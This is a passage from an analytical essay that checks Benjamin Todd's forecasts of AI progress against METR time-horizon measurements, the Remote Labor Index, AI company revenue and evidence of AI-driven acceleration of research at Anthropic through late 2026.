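METR did not regard this as a fixed limit on the models' abilities. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thought better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

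Whether the gap was growing matters more for Todd's forecast. Scores under human review rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores on the tests, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. It shrank to about four points when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The study is therefore strong evidence that test scores overstated the usefulness of unrevised AI code, but weak evidence that real usefulness was growing more slowly than those scores.

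### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the paid work Todd had in mind. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the original brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

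In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. METR's software results imply a success rate of about 17% on tasks of 11.5 hours, based on GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and the slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve. The comparison is rough because the projects varied widely in length, but it supports the view that software horizons overstated what AI could do in other kinds of work.

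The score then rose quickly. It had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table gives 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These projects are mostly outside software, and people judge the results, so the increase is evidence against the idea that AI was improving only on work a program can grade. It is weaker evidence about the missing context that Ho described, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with other people and made sure each brief contained enough information to do the work. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) argued in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the index would not mean AI could automate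 whole jobs.

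## What had happened to the trend and to Todd's forecasts by late 2026

While scores on the Remote Labor Index were rising, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. In January 2026, METR replaced its original collection of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

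### A faster trend since 2024

The new collection left the long-run trend alone but made recent progress look faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about seven in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The choice of starting year therefore matters more than the choice of tasks. The new tasks enlarged the acceleration but did not create it, because both collections show faster growth since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thought they probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

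*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on the update, predicted that the fast growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a very low base, and that spending could not keep growing so fast once it made up a large share of all computing costs.

### Readings beyond the range of the tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 gave Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured at the time, a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. On 14 January, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she allowed for the faster pace continuing.

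By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who worked at METR by then, did not take the exact number literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers almost 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

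The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks. Its horizon depended heavily on how it did on the few very long ones, and the time humans would need for those was often a guess. The choice of statistical method also mattered more. In March, METR fixed a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

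In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By September, the best models had passed 16 hours. METR had not published horizons for some other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, when it last updated the list on its page.

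### Scoring the projections for 2026

Todd had expected AI to complete six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 if horizons doubled every seven months, and tasks "almost twice as long", or roughly a day, if they doubled every four months. He must mean a working day of about eight hours, since METR measures human working time and 24 hours would be four times as long as six.

Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours passed both marks in February, ten months early. The bottom of its confidence interval was below six hours, so that estimate alone was not conclusive, but later models went well beyond it. In November, METR published results from a new set of longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

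| Projection for the end of 2026 | Task length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | 6 hours | Too low; passed in February |
| Four-month doubling, as Todd stated it | 8-hour working day | Too low; passed in February |
| The same projection, if "a day" meant 24 hours | 24 hours | Too low; passed by November |
| Four-month doubling, correctly calculated | 32 to 42 hours | About right, at roughly 40 hours |

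Todd was therefore right to take the faster trend seriously, but his arithmetic made it hard to see how much that trend implied. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached 40 hours in about April 2028.

Todd's main projection, that AI would be able to do half of multi-week tasks by late 2028, also looks too slow. At the pace METR reported in November, a 40-hour horizon would reach two working weeks by spring 2027 and a working month (167 hours) by about the middle of that year. METR's original 80% interval for a one-month horizon began in late 2028. Kwa and colleagues' forecast from the 2024–2025 trend alone, which gave even odds of reaching that horizon in 2027 or early 2028, has held up better.

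Todd made a similar mistake about mathematics. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

### Todd's October 2026 revision

Todd rewrote his AGI article for 80,000 Hours in October 2026. He still called METR's graph "likely the world's most important benchmark", but said the doubling time had been four months since 2024. He also described its tasks as close approximations of real AI research. That description is generous, since METR considers the tasks much cleaner than most paid work.

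With the 50% horizon off the scale, he extrapolated the 80% horizon instead. Models could do three-hour tasks at that rate in September 2026. He expected month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. If H is the target length, the wait in months is

wait = 4 × log₂(H / 3 hours)

At this rate, the time horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in 23 months, in August 2028, and two working years (about 4,000 hours) 18 months later, in early 2030. His dates are therefore correct for the trend he assumed, but they depend on counting working time. The horizon would not reach a calendar month of 720 hours until spring 2029. If the doubling time returned to seven months, it would not reach even a working month until early 2030.

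This forecast goes much further than his first one. The 80% horizon has usually been a quarter to a fifth of the 50% horizon, so an 80% horizon of one month implies a 50% horizon of four or five months. His March 2025 projection for the end of 2028 was about two weeks.

In his January note for METR, Kwa called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and pointed out that it can fall when a model gets better at very hard tasks.

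Todd also used AI companies' revenue, which is evidence independent of METR. Leading AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year, and their revenue had grown 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. He guessed that a system earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, meaning it could do most remote work. Reaching that hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years if revenue grew 3-fold annually and 2.7 years if it grew 5.5-fold, which Todd rounded to four and two and a half years. Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, but Todd acknowledged that the $10 trillion threshold is an order-of-magnitude guess.

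His other evidence was about programming. In surveys at Anthropic, employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the current speedup at AI companies was about twofold. It projected a 20-fold speedup by 2028 if the trend continued, which it thought would be enough to make AI progress noticeably faster.

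Faster coding speeds up only part of a programmer's job. If coding takes a fraction f of someone's time and AI makes it u times as fast, their overall output rises by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/u)

Todd gave the example of an engineer who spends half their working time coding. Coding ten times as fast makes the engineer 1.8 times as productive, and coding 20 times as fast only makes them 1.9 times as productive.

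Todd used this example in his case against rapid progress, where he kept most of his 2025 caveats. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but remain poor at long, vague ones that require a lot of context. Even a model that could do year-long coding tasks might manage only days or weeks of messier work. Todd considered such a model close to AGI but not quite there.

Todd gave rough odds for three scenarios, assuming no major pause in AI development. He put 40% on a fast one, in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and 30% on a medium one, in which this happens more slowly but before 2036. The remaining 30% covered everything else, including a long period in which AI remains a tool. He said these numbers could move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day". In spring 2025 he had given roughly even odds that AI would sustain its own progress before growth in computing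 power and staff slowed. The two forecasts address slightly different questions, but he was not clearly more confident despite the graph's rapid rise since then.

### METR's new tasks and its tests of judgment

METR published its replacement for the saturated task collection on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The team added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work.

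According to Faisal, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. This rate falls between Time Horizon 1.1's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it shows neither the predicted slowdown nor a further acceleration. It supports Todd's use of four months.

Two of the new tests measured skills that the graph does not. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's own researchers graded the designs. A good evaluation has to reveal something useful about a model, and no program can check that. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. Both skills matter for automating research, since a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and which arguments are sound.

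The models did worse than people at scoring arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design. Most likely, the best designs were close to useful but not good enough to adopt. Models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", so the newer models were a considerable improvement.

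This is some evidence for the objection Todd thought might be most important, that reinforcement learning works less well when success is hard to define or slow to confirm. But it does not show that progress on such work has stopped. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expected trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, so nobody can yet extrapolate a trend for judgment as Todd did for software.

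### How the graph compares with work inside AI companies

OpenAI published its own comparison that week, reporting that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used this and similar data from Google to attack several forecasts. One was an extrapolation by Todd that estimated METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks.

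Naam calculated that, at 80% success, the horizons estimated in this way were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for its internal work.

The comparison exaggerates the problem with METR's measurements. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmarks, whereas Todd's October article gives an 80% horizon of three hours on METR's own tasks. Three hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure, rather than 133 times. If OpenAI counted its employees' own working time, their knowledge of the projects could explain much of the remaining gap, since Kwa and colleagues had found that maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors on the same jobs.

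Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. This would matter a great deal at 80% success, because if one task in five is impossible, an AI has to complete all the others to reach 80%.

Naam's more serious charge is that the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay Todd's forecast, by about 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, horizons on METR's tasks would become less and less useful for predicting when AI could do a researcher's job. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish such a trend.

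### Faster progress at Anthropic

Todd had cared about task length because he expected AI to start speeding up AI research. METR looked directly for this speedup at Anthropic and published the result on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

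The confidence interval was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR thought research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase. By that estimate, if the rate doubled, AI added at least half of the earlier rate. METR also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

Kwa and colleagues had expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The timing fits, because public models reached about 40 hours that autumn.

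Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Cotra, who had not worked on the report, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Earlier that week, in the filing for its stock-market listing, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra also noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation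 leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

That is the intelligence explosion Todd described in 2025, but the evidence does not show that it has begun. A single doubling in speed is not enough to tell whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

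### How precise the measurements are

Several critics have asked whether METR's data can support such detailed forecasts. *How to game the METR plot*, written when METR released its first result for Opus 4.5, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of 2025. Getting one or two more right could raise a model's horizon significantly. A company could also improve its model's score by training it on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

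One more success out of 14 raises the success rate by 7 percentage points. Near the middle of a curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, that corresponds to a horizon about a third longer, and two more successes correspond to a horizon about 80% longer. The effect on METR's estimate would be smaller because the curve also has to fit all the other tasks. This sensitivity to a few results makes it unwise to rank two models with similar horizons, but it matters less for a trend in which horizons have grown more than a thousandfold.

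Changing the shape of the curve doesn't alter the trend much either. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaced METR's S-shaped curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer. Across 18 leading models, the 80% horizon doubled every 111 to 121 days, or about four months. This is useful support for Todd's revised forecast because the method, unlike METR's, doesn't tie the 80% horizon to the 50% one with a fixed formula.

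A different definition of the horizon changes the result far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the people who attempted METR's tasks, who also succeeded less often as tasks got longer. It defines the horizon as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and the author expected models to match people at all lengths in about 2026 or 2027.

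Much of that difference follows from the geometry. If β is the slope of the model's curve and b is the slope of the human curve, and both stay fixed, the logarithm of the crossing point grows faster than that of the 50% horizon by a factor of

β / (β − b)

A human curve 72% as steep as the model's is enough to lower the estimate from 6.8 months to 1.9. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to the human success rate, which METR considers a poor guide to ability.

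The most direct check of the human times was *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), posted on 29 November by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from only a few people or an estimate. ErnestScribbler accounted for that uncertainty throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the confidence intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider.

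Individual horizons could be much less accurate if the human times were all wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

These errors are fairly small for Todd's purposes. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error in the starting point moves his date for month-long tasks by about five months, and a 10% error in the doubling time moves it by a little over two months.

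ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short and the true trend would be even faster than measured. Witkin had worried about the opposite, that long tasks looked too long because METR had not timed enough specialists. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for the bias.
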